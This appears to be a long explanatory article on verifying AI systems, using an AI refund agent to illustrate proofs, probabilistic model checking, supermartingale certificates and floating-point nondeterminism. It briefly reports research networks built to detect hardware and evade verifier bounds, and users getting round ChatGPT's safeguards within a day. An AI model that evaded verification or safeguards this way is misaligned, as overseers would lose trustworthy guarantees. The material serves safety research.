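# How randomness, uncertainty and complexity affect the verification of AI systems

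## What verifying an AI system means

Verifying an AI system means establishing, by proof or measurement, that it has a required property, such as never taking a forbidden action. Engineers have verified other machines for decades. Chip makers routinely run automated proof tools on their circuit designs, and researchers have proved the correctness of a C compiler and an operating system kernel. This is called formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a property in every case the model covers. The method suits AI systems poorly because many of them behave randomly, they work in surroundings that nobody can describe completely, and their behaviour depends on very large sets of numbers (weights) produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

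Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent is a large language model, a neural network that generates text. It reads the customer's message and uses tools to look up the order and, if needed, call a payment service. The shop has one firm rule, which is that the agent must never pay out more than $100 without staff approval.

### Three inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as checking whether a model S of the system satisfies a property Φ when it runs in a model E of its environment. For a shop that uses a language model to make payments, S covers the language model and the software that carries its tool calls to the payment service. E covers the customers, the order database and the staff who approve payments. Φ could be that, in every run, any payment above $100 comes after an approval for that payment.

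Each of the three descriptions can be wrong. For ordinary software, S is the easiest to get right, because the engineer has the program text or the circuit diagram and mostly needs to leave out irrelevant detail. A trained network is much harder to simplify in this way. Some learning systems also keep changing as new data arrive, so a proof about one version may not cover a later one.

Engineers usually prefer a model of E that allows more than could happen in reality, for instance one in which customers can send any text. A proof that holds for this model also covers every real customer. However, the model can also produce false alarms, which are violations that depend on behaviour that would never occur. Seshia and his co-authors expect so many false alarms for a car in city traffic that verification becomes useless in practice.

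Mistakes in Φ are harder to notice. The version above applies to each payment separately, so an agent that pays the same customer $90 four times in an afternoon satisfies it, which is probably not what the shop intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that a verifier using a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. That report then causes further harm because people rely on it.

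### Yes, no and timeout

A "yes" answer means that Φ holds in every case that S and E cover. Some tools attach a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check.

A "no" answer normally comes with a counterexample, which is one concrete run that breaks the property. For the refund agent, the counterexample would consist of a particular customer message, the agent's response, and a payment of $140 with no approval before it. Engineers can replay the run on the real system. If the payment goes through, they have found a fault. If it does not, S or E allowed something that cannot happen and needs to be corrected to exclude it.

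The verifier often runs out of time before reaching a verdict. It is a mistake to treat a timeout as a near-pass, even after a long search has found no violation, because one may exist but be hard to find.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers scores these outcomes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules: a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earns for fifteen correct ones. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect results and finished with a score of zero.

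The competition's organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running it through the network. There is no similarly easy way to check a tool's claim that the network has the required property, so a longer-term goal of the competition is to require a proof with each such claim. Currently, some of the test problems have answers that their designers know in advance, or contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary search tends to miss.

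Timeouts are common enough to matter even for networks that are tiny compared with a language model. While preparing one of the benchmarks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool timed out on 2,994 of them, or about 5 percent. On one classifier, it timed out on about one question in seven.

### Sound and complete

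A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether the property is true in every case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a weaker definition of completeness, in which a verifier that can return true, false or unknown is complete if it returns true whenever the property is true.

It is easy to build a verifier that is only sound or only complete. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A program that searches for bad inputs and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and his co-authors define the term, because it always answers "true" when no bad input exists. But it is unsound, because the search can miss bad inputs. Much everyday testing of AI systems works this way.

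A verifier is sound only with respect to its model of the network, which may differ from the deployed network. Szász and colleagues note that verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function with exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds and may add numbers in a varying order. They built networks that detect such features of the hardware and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested, including ones that are sound for the mathematical function, failed to give correct bounds for these networks once deployed. In terms of the three inputs, the proof was correct for S, but S was the wrong model of the deployed network. A proof from a sound verifier therefore does not guarantee how the deployed network will behave, although the result does not mean that such proofs routinely fail for ordinary networks, because an attacker has to plant this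 behaviour on purpose.

For agents built on language models, Dantas and colleagues found no verification approach that is sound, complete and able to scale to realistic tasks, let alone one that also keeps the agent useful. This is partly because computing power is limited and partly because, for certain classes of system, no program can settle every case, however long it runs.

### Never, eventually, and with probability at most p

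The $100 rule states that something never happens. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave such statements the name of safety properties and set them apart from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property. (In AI, "safety" more often means the absence of serious harm, which is a broader idea.)

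Tripakis (2019) explains in *Safety and Liveness* that a safety violation shows up in a finite error trace, while a liveness violation needs an infinite one. A log with a single unapproved payment of $140 is enough to show a safety violation. But no log can show that a customer will never receive a decision, since it may come tomorrow. In practice, adding a deadline solves this problem, because "a decision within 48 hours" is a safety property that a log can refute.

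They also need different proofs. To prove safety, Lamport looked for a statement that is true at the start and that no single step can make false, so it stays true however long the program runs. In his example, one process adds messages to a buffer with room for b messages and another removes them. The number of messages stays between 0 and b whichever process moves next. For the refund agent, the statement would be "every payment over $100 so far has an approval", which is true before the first payment. Whether every later step preserves it depends on what controls the model's access to payments. If the model can call the payment service with any amount, a single step can make the statement false, and the proof fails. The proof works if every payment must pass through a guard, a small separate program that rejects unapproved payments over $100, and it then needs no claim about the language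 model.

Liveness proofs need an assumption that safety proofs don't. In Lamport's setting, processes move in an arbitrary order, so proving that anything ever gets done requires excluding runs in which the same process moves every time. The shop would likewise have to assume that its staff eventually answer requests for approval.

When behaviour is random, it may be impossible to show that a violation never happens, so the natural requirement is that it happens with probability at most p. This bound needs a unit, such as per conversation. Suppose the agent makes an unapproved payment in one conversation out of 100,000. Over a million independent conversations, the shop should expect ten such payments, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. All of these requirements can be written in formal languages. Temporal logics express "always" and "eventually", and probabilistic versions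 add the bound p, which a probabilistic model checker can compute if the underlying probabilities are known.

### Proofs, estimates and clean test records

Imagine three reports on the refund agent. Engineers have proved that no run of their model contains an unapproved payment above $100. Auditors have sampled conversations and concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability (the chance of a violation in one use) is below 1 in 10,000 for messages like those they sampled. Testers have spent two weeks trying to trick the agent, without success. These reports support very different conclusions, though a manager could sum up all three as "verified safe".

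The testers' report is the weakest evidence, because their attempts are not a representative sample of how the system is used and so cannot show how often it fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it over several months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. This kind of testing finds faults that developers can then fix. When it finds none, there may be no faults, or the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

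Dalrymple and his co-authors consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in. They write that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as the conditions stay the same. Even "probably" overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without a failure about 37 percent of the time. The conditions may also change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A difference between the situations in which a system was tested and those in which people use it is called distribution shift, and no amount of testing in the old situations removes it.

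Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and standardised tests are at level 2. Levels 4 and 5 are automated tools that keep generating new inputs to make the system fail. A level 6 method would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, and a level 8 method also shows, after a finite time, how much remains uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero when there is an outright proof. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only levels 8 to 10 give what they regard as strong guarantees. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction within "guaranteed safety by design" between systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems with a guaranteed probability of meeting it.

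The auditors' figure does not quite reach level 9. A procedure that computes a bound from samples at 95 percent confidence can be wrong up to one time in twenty, whereas a sound bound is never wrong relative to its model. However, the engineers proved something about a description of the agent, while the auditors measured the agent that the shop actually runs. If the description leaves out a second route to the payment service, the auditors may well catch what the proof does not cover.

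### Six sources of difficulty

People often call an AI system "unpredictable" and leave it there. The word covers several conditions that call for different remedies.

| Difficulty | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Variation that follows a known or knowable probability distribution | The model draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same complaint can lead to a refund on one occasion and a request for a receipt on another |
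| Nondeterminism | Variation to which the model assigns no probabilities, so that a proof must cover every possibility | Two refund requests arrive together and the payment service may process either one first |
| Uncertainty | Lack of knowledge about the right model of the system, its surroundings or the requirement | Nobody knows what customers will write after the shop opens in a new country, or whether the $100 limit applies per payment or per customer |
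| Size | More parts and possible situations than a verifier can work through | The possible conversations of 1,000 words outnumber anything a computer could list |
| Opacity | Lack of a humanly understood account of why the system produces its outputs, even when all its weights can be read | Engineers can print every weight and still cannot explain why the agent refused a particular claim |
| Brittleness | A tendency to fail when the input or situation changes slightly | The agent asks for approval when a customer claims "$140" and pays at once when the customer writes "one hundred and forty dollars" |

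Randomness and uncertainty are different. If a shop knew the exact probability of every response its agent could give, it would have no uncertainty about the agent, but the responses would still be random. Collecting more logs reduces the uncertainty but not the randomness. Nondeterminism is partly the modeller's choice. The environment model E can describe the same customers using estimated frequencies for their messages, or it can allow them to write anything. The second option gives a stronger proof if one exists, and more false alarms if it does not.

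An AI system can be brittle without being random. An agent that always chose the most likely next word would lose most of its random variation but could keep all its weak spots, failing on the same wording every time. Large systems aren't necessarily opaque, either. Anyone can see why a price list with ten million entries gives the answer it does.

### Where the question came from

Two of these difficulties, nondeterminism and size, are older than modern AI. Lamport argued that human-written programs that run several processes at once can execute in so many possible orders that exhaustive testing is impossible. Seshia and colleagues extended the formal approach to learned systems in a white paper for a 2016 workshop on safety and control for AI. The scheme of S, E and Φ comes from that paper.

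A few years earlier, the discussion had centred on whether people could understand the system. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser summarised a common view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The view was that testing a black box gives some confidence, and a system whose workings people can inspect allows further checks. But many of the most useful AI methods, including neural networks, are the least transparent. Logic-based systems are more transparent because their knowledge consists of written statements with a precise meaning, and some of them are well suited to formal proof.

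Muehlhauser quoted engineers who made this point. Nusser reported in 2009 that safety specialists regard neural networks "with suspicion" even when their accuracy is high, because it isn't feasible to prove that they perform well on all possible inputs. In 2002, Fleming and Purshouse wrote about evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate solutions through partly random mutation and recombination. They thought safety-critical uses seemed unpromising at first sight, because the method has a "stochastic nature" and doesn't guarantee results good enough for live use.

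That objection is sound for an algorithm that searches while in use, because a run of bad luck can produce a bad answer. It is weaker when engineers run the search in advance, pick one result and freeze it, because the product may then contain no randomness. The remaining problem is opacity. Mitchell, whom Muehlhauser also quoted, described evolved programs so long and so full of irrelevant parts that working out what they do is sometimes almost impossible.

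Muehlhauser had his own doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may well be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a web of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether the same is true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. One can query a Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement, which the logical system may not allow. Muehlhauser also wondered whether the two categories are really distinct, since either kind of system can in principle express the same probabilistic model. Some apparent transparency may also come from the user interface. MIRI's post mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system displayed its information unclearly.

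Formal proof had limits even for the transparent systems. Fox observed in 1993, in a passage Muehlhauser cited, that a proof can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of use. Readable rules do not remove this uncertainty about E and Φ.

The competition results show that some properties of opaque systems can be proved, contrary to the other half of the common view. Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with 1,982 proofs about trained neural networks. The tool produced them from the weights and an exact definition of the arithmetic, without an explanation of why the networks behave as they do. Many of the proofs cover only small changes to a single input, on networks far smaller than the one that handles the shop's refunds.

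## Randomness with known probabilities

The image classifiers in the verification competition are fixed functions, so the same image always gets the same label. The refund agent's answers vary at random, but if engineers know the probabilities, they can still prove that the probability of an overpayment is at most p.

### The refund agent as a Markov chain

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each of the others in the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. Here is a chain for a single refund case, with invented numbers.

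| Current state | Next state and probability |
|---|---|
| Read (the agent reads the message) | Paid correctly 0.7; Ask 0.299; Overpaid 0.001 |
| Ask (the agent asks the customer a question) | Read 0.9; Paid correctly 0.1 |
| Paid correctly | none, the case is closed |
| Overpaid | none, the case is closed |

The agent overpays in one reading out of 1,000, but it may read several messages in the same case, so the risk per case is higher. Let x be the probability that a case now in Read ends in an overpayment. The agent either overpays at once, with probability 0.001, or asks a question, with probability 0.299. After a question, the case returns to Read with probability 0.9 and again faces the risk x. Therefore

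x = 0.001 + 0.299 × 0.9x

which gives x = 0.001 / 0.7309, or about 0.00137.

If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this agent and 1,000 cases, that is about 75 percent. If most overpayments come from one popular complaint template, they are not independent and will arrive in clusters. The shop should still expect an average of 1.37 overpayments per 1,000 cases, but any particular 1,000 is more likely to have none.

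The chain also assumes that the agent behaves the same way after its fifth question as after its first, which is unlikely. Engineers can fix this by splitting Ask into "first question", "second question" and so on, but this adds more states to the chain.

### Writing the requirement down and checking it

In 1994, Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a logic for such requirements. Its operator F ("future") means that something eventually holds, so P≤0.002 [F overpaid] means that the probability of eventually reaching an overpayment is at most 0.002. This is true of the chain above, but it would be false with a limit of 0.001. Another operator, G, means that something holds at every step. Dantas and colleagues suggest rewriting the rules for language-model agents in this form. For example, "Authenticate before data access" would become a limit of, say,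 0.01 on the probability of access without authentication.

PRISM and Storm are the best-known programs for checking PCTL formulas. PRISM dates from around 2002, and engineers have used it to check communication protocols such as Bluetooth, in which devices make random choices. The user describes the system in PRISM's small modelling language, which Storm also reads, and adds a formula. The program computes the probability and reports whether it is within the bound.

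Equations with two unknowns are easy to solve by hand, but for millions of states, the tools often use value iteration. It starts by giving Overpaid the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it replaces the value of every open state with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. After k rounds, the value of a state is the probability of an overpayment within k steps. For Read, this probability is 0.001 after one round, 0.00127 after three, 0.00134 after five and 0.00136 after seven.

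These values approach the true answer from below, so a program that stops too early reports a failure probability that is too low and makes the system look safer than it is. Small changes between successive values are not a reliable sign to stop, because in a chain that moves slowly the values can barely change while still far from the limit. Careful implementations compute a second sequence that approaches the answer from above and stop when the two are close together.

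### Adding choices without probabilities

The shop may know the probabilities for the agent's behavior but not for the customers'. A Markov decision process represents this by allowing a choice between several actions in a state, with known probabilities for what follows each action but not for the choice itself. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Fixing the policy reduces the process to an ordinary Markov chain.

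Suppose a customer in Ask can either answer the question, with the odds in the table, or ignore it and repeat the demand, which always sends the case back to Read. Value iteration now takes the larger of the two values at Ask. The worst customer always repeats the demand, so the equation becomes x = 0.001 + 0.299x, which gives about 0.00143. The bound of 0.002 therefore holds for every customer, including one who switches between the two tactics. Proving this takes exact probabilities for the agent but no statistics about customers. If the agent's probabilities are known only within ranges, the calculation has to allow for the worst value in each range.

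Both kinds of model are prone to state explosion. One refund case has four states, but ten cases open at the same time have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states, and twenty have about a trillion. If the cases do not affect each other, engineers can check one and multiply the probabilities. If the cases share something, such as a daily limit on refunds, engineers have to consider the joint states. The problem is much worse for text, because a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can continue a prompt in more than 10²² ways within five tokens.

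### Why a sampling language model can never promise "never"

For each possible next token i, a language model computes a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the model favours high scores. Since the exponential of any finite number is positive, every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Therefore, if the model samples from the full softmax, the claim "it never outputs this text" is false for every prompt and every text short enough to fit. This follows without inspecting the weights. Further training can lower a token's score, but the score stays finite, so the token's probability stays positive.

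For the shop, the relevant text is the tool call that pays out $140. Its probability may be tiny. If the call has 20 tokens and each has a probability of one in 1,000, the whole call has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which any business can ignore. But someone has to establish that probability, and the property to prove again has the form "with probability at most p".

The argument holds for exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, at temperature 1, a token that scores more than about 104 below the highest-scoring token gets a probability of exactly zero, because the computer cannot represent a number that small. A guarantee based on this would depend on the number format, which an engineer might change to save memory.

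Greedy decoding is a more dependable way to get a probability of exactly zero. It always takes the token with the highest score, so each prompt has only one possible output. Engineers can run the model to see that output, but this doesn't tell them what the model will do on prompts they haven't tried.

Truncated sampling keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, for example the top 40, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. A text is then impossible for a given prompt if any of its tokens is outside the set kept at that step. This too has to be checked for each prompt.

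A mask gives a much stronger result. It is a small program that sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before sampling, which makes their probability zero for any prompt and any weights. Masks are hard to write. The same string can often be built from different tokens, so the mask has to track the text produced so far, and a mask that blocks "$140" still allows "one hundred and forty dollars". Masks work best on output with a rigid format, such as the amount field of a payment call, where they do much the same job as a guard.

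### Model checking applied to language models

Since 2025, several groups have built Markov chains from actual language models. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, made each possible text a state and each next token a transition. To keep the chain small, they followed only the most likely tokens at each step, until these covered a chosen share of the probability or reached a maximum number. They grouped all other tokens into a single "rest" state. The method relies on there usually being only a few likely next tokens. Across 153 sample prompts, the three most likely tokens of Google's Gemma models covered more than 90 percent of the probability on average.

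Their largest chain had 260,351 states and covered five tokens of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, after the words "The player won because". Building the description took more than six hours, and checking it with Storm took another seven. The probability of text leaning towards male terms was 3.65 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for female terms.

Gross and his co-authors call such results exact, but they are exact only for the shortened process. For the full model, they are lower bounds. With the 80 percent share used here, each step may discard a fifth of the probability, so after five steps as much as two thirds can end up in the rest state, or more if the cap on the number of tokens is reached before the 80 percent share. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the model can't produce the text. In a two-token test on a small Gemma model, a cap of nine tokens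 per step cut the chain from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the result from 0.005 to 0.004.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) later accounted for the discarded probability in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They proved that the true probability lies between the value computed from the chain and that value plus the probability of the texts they cut off. If a chain for the refund agent shows overpayments with probability 0.1 percent and leaves out texts with a total probability of 2 percent, the true figure is between 0.1 and 2.1 percent, so it is unclear whether the agent meets a limit of 1 percent. Their program can narrow the interval by expanding the largest omitted branches. It can also find the most likely violation, which gives engineers a concrete text to examine.

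These chains have no loops because a text only gets longer. The checker can therefore work backwards from the finished texts in a single pass, without the repeated rounds of value iteration.

Their main test case was a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. It has four layers, a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible part descriptions. They examined eight versions trained on different amounts of data, building 37,554 chains and running 262,878 checks on one laptop-class computer. The version trained on 15 percent of the data answered every test question correctly under greedy decoding, but it assigned over 9 percent of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never picks and sampling would sometimes produce. In versions trained on very little data, the most likely of these hidden plans put the manufacturing steps in the wrong order. Ordinary accuracy tests could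 not have revealed this because they check only the top answer.

The chains were much larger when the model spread its probability over many continuations. They averaged 934 states for the version trained on 1 percent of the data and 16 for the version trained on 10 percent. A model that spreads its probability more widely is therefore harder to verify by this method, even when the architecture is identical.

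*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for the probability that a language model eventually produces harmful text. All this work starts from a given prompt. The manufacturing model is unusual because all its inputs can be listed, unlike the messages customers might write to the shop.

Verification can also cover a deterministic language model acting in a random environment. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let language models choose the moves in small simulated tasks. One was a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. They fixed the random seeds so that a model always gave the same answer in the same situation. Their tool then queried the model in every reachable state, built the resulting chain and gave it to Storm.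 The size of the language model doesn't affect this method, which uses only the model's answers, but the number of states in the task does. The models had to choose without any memory of earlier moves, and they generally did worse than controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

Deployed agents have no ready-made list of states. *ProbGuard* (2025) groups an agent's situations into a limited set of states, learns the transition probabilities from logs of past runs, and checks PCTL queries while the agent works. It raises an alert when the probability of staying safe drops below a threshold. Another tool, AgentGuard, learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs. The probabilities in such models are estimates, so the accuracy of any result computed from them depends on the quality of the logs. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found only one work, ProbGuard, that dealt with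 probabilistic safety, and none that applied PRISM-style checking to the plans of language-model agents.

### Supermartingale certificates

There is a way to bound the risk without computing the probability for every state. Someone proposes a function V that gives each state a number, which one can think of as a danger score. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
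- From any state that is not yet unsafe, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Let V be a function that assigns a nonnegative number to each state of the system, and at least 1 to every unsafe state. If the value of V is a supermartingale as the system runs, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the starting state.

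The proof considers runs of n steps that stop early if the system becomes unsafe. The expected value of V at the end of a run is at most V(start), because no step raises V on average. V is at least 1 at the end of runs that became unsafe and at least 0 at the end of all others, so the probability that the system becomes unsafe within n steps is at most V(start). This bound holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit.

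In the refund case, V can be 1 for Overpaid, 0 for Paid correctly, 0.0014 for Read and 0.0013 for Ask. The expected next value from Read is 0.001 + 0.299 × 0.0013, or about 0.00139, which is below 0.0014. The expected next value from Ask is 0.9 × 0.0014, or 0.00126, which is below 0.0013. The risk per case is therefore at most 0.0014, slightly above the exact answer. These four values are a certificate. A certificate can be hard to find, but any method of finding one is acceptable.

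The method is most useful when a system runs for a long time. For example, an account might gain $100 with probability 0.6 and lose $100 with probability 0.4 at each step, possibly forever, and fail if its balance reaches zero. Let V be (2/3)ᵐ, where m is the balance in hundreds of dollars. The expected next value of V equals its present value, so an account that starts with $2,000 has at most a (2/3)²⁰ chance, or about 0.03 percent, of ever reaching zero. The risk stays small because the balance tends to move away from zero.

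The refund agent has no such drift. It faces the same risk in every case, so an overpayment is certain to happen eventually in an endless series of cases. A certificate for the whole series would need V(start) to be at least 1 and would therefore guarantee nothing.

Robots and vehicles have continuous states, such as angles and speeds, so nobody can list V's values in a table. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2022), Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger trained a second neural network to act as V for a neural network controller. Their version of V has to fall by a fixed amount on average, which proves that the system reaches a target region with probability 1. In later work, they extended the method to prove that a system reaches its target and avoids unsafe states with at least a given probability. They tested it on small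 simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum.

One program trains V and another checks the conditions on a grid of points, using a bound on how fast the functions can change to cover the space between them. Wherever the check fails, the training program gets new examples. The bound is often too loose to prove high probabilities. Badings, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2025) improved it by working with the logarithm of V, and verified controllers for probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent. The method is mainly limited by the size of the grid, since with 100 intervals per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. The random disturbances must also follow a known distribution.

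### A billion self-modifications

Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that a small failure probability is not enough for an AI system that rewrites its own code. The piece introduced a paper written with Herreshoff for MIRI on systems that build successors with the same goals. The concern was that each rewrite might bring its own independent chance of catastrophe, for instance by damaging the part of the code that represents the goals. Testing a new version on sample problems always leaves some such chance. A proof with true axioms removes it, so the risk does not grow with the number of rewrites, though Yudkowsky did not claim that proof brings absolute safety. Yudkowsky thought proof was feasible here because the rewriting takes place inside a computer chip, which is highly deterministic, even though the world outside is not.

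In online discussions, Yudkowsky put the number of rewrites at a billion and argued that any independent failure probability would then add up to about 1. If each rewrite has probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n rewrites is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a billion rewrites, failure is practically certain if p is one in a million, but the chance is 63 percent if p is one in a billion and 0.1 percent if p is one in a trillion. His claim therefore doesn't hold for every positive p. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, p must be below about one in 100 billion, which is far lower than anyone could show by testing each new version.

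Several people questioned the assumption of independence. One commenter pointed out that a design either has a flaw that corrupts its rewrites or it doesn't, so ten clean rewrites are some evidence about the eleventh. This is correct, though they are little evidence about flaws that show up rarely. Another objected that later versions might find and repair the mistakes of earlier ones. The reply was that the mistake may be in the code that looks for mistakes.

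Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, proposed supermartingales as an alternative to logical proof, because they can bound the total risk over very long periods even when every step is random. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the same problems, tried to make this concrete with the example of a civilisation that controls a share X of all resources and is finished if X reaches zero. If its strategy never lowers X on average, the probability that it survives for ever is at least its present share. But Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal, since it doesn't show how to find such a strategy. Steinhardt replied that the restatement suggests a rule, which is to take a risk only if one expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks by at least as much.

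Yudkowsky objected that the numbers have to come from somewhere. If they come from tests, they hold only while conditions stay the same. This is a fair criticism of the proposal as it stood. Randomness at every step doesn't have to end in failure, as the supermartingale argument and the example of the account with a growing balance show. But the argument works only if the risk shrinks as the system runs, and somebody has to prove that it does. In the pendulum experiments, the researchers could prove this because they had the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances, and because the controllers stayed fixed after training. For an AI system that rewrites itself, nobody knows what V should measure.

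In an interview with the mathematician John Baez, Yudkowsky said that self-improving AI could avoid terrible mistakes by being "conservative externally and deterministic internally". A commenter found the requirement of internal determinism bizarre, because engineers routinely prove the correctness of hardware designs that are highly nondeterministic inside, and programmers have known since Dijkstra's work in the 1970s that a nondeterministic program can be easier to prove correct than a deterministic one. Someone else argued that a deterministic system that passes a test once will pass it again under the same circumstances. The first commenter replied that the discussion was about proofs, not tests.

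The commenter is right that proof doesn't require determinism. A proof about a nondeterministic design covers every order in which events can happen, so no failure probability is left over. The reply doesn't weaken the argument about accumulating risk, because that argument requires a rewrite to carry no appreciable risk of its own, and a nondeterministic design with a proof meets this requirement as well as a deterministic one.

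Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also argued about this in person, and the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), shows that they were closer than their online exchange suggests. Yudkowsky was content for an AI system to use probabilities to reason about the outside world, and wanted something like theorem-proving only at the core, where the system changes itself. He would also have welcomed a statistical guarantee of 99.999 percent, but he did not believe that testing could get a complex system even to 90 percent, because a far more intelligent system would operate in conditions that no test had covered. Steinhardt thought that any system able to function in a changing world would already need to be robust to such changes, and he did not want to rely entirely on formal proof. Neither had a method for the probabilistic case. The abstract of the paper on self-modification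 calls its extension to probabilistic environments "very crude" and leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to accept.

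## Why the same input can give different outputs

The same prompt can give different outputs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. A shop that uses greedy decoding may get several different replies when it sends its refund agent the same complaint a hundred times. This unintended variation comes from the way computers add numbers, and it affects proofs as well as tests.

### Addition depends on the order

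Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it computes 1000 + 4 = 1004 and rounds to 1000. The other two 4s are lost to rounding in the same way, so the total is 1000. If the computer instead adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

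Real formats keep more digits but have the same weakness. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives this example. It also reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

### How other people's requests change the answer

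Most language models run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. Each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, has its own small program, called a kernel. The kernels that generate text normally combine the cores' partial results in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Engineers often blame varying outputs on cores adding their partial results to a total as soon as they finish, in an order that changes from run to run, but the lab found that this is not the cause for language models.

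However, that order can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on a GPU with two cores. With one row, each core adds half of it, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each core adds whole rows, computing ((a + b) + c) + d for each. If every sum is rounded to three significant digits, the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 gives 1010 in the first order and 1000 in the second.

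The agent's scores for one customer's complaint can depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between the users' requests. The shop has no probability distribution for this traffic, so the variation is nondeterminism, not randomness. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation, because the seed determines the random draws but not the scores.

A difference in the last digits rarely matters, since the gap between the top two tokens' scores is usually much larger. But if the scores are nearly tied, the difference can change which token is chosen, and every later token then continues a different text. Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.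 All the replies had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further later on. These frequencies depend on the traffic during the test, so they don't measure a fixed property of the model.

Both birthplaces are correct, so this split did no harm. The refund agent could have a near-tie between calling the payment service and asking for a receipt. Test scores can also vary. Zhao and colleagues cite gaps of up to 70 percent between the best and worst scores of hosted models in repeated runs, with settings that should have made the runs identical.

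### Reproducible kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. In the example with two cores, fixing the order wastes time at some batch sizes. The kernel could always compute (a + b) + (c + d), but with four rows this adds an unnecessary step, since both cores are busy anyway. If it instead never split a row, one core would be idle when there is only one row.

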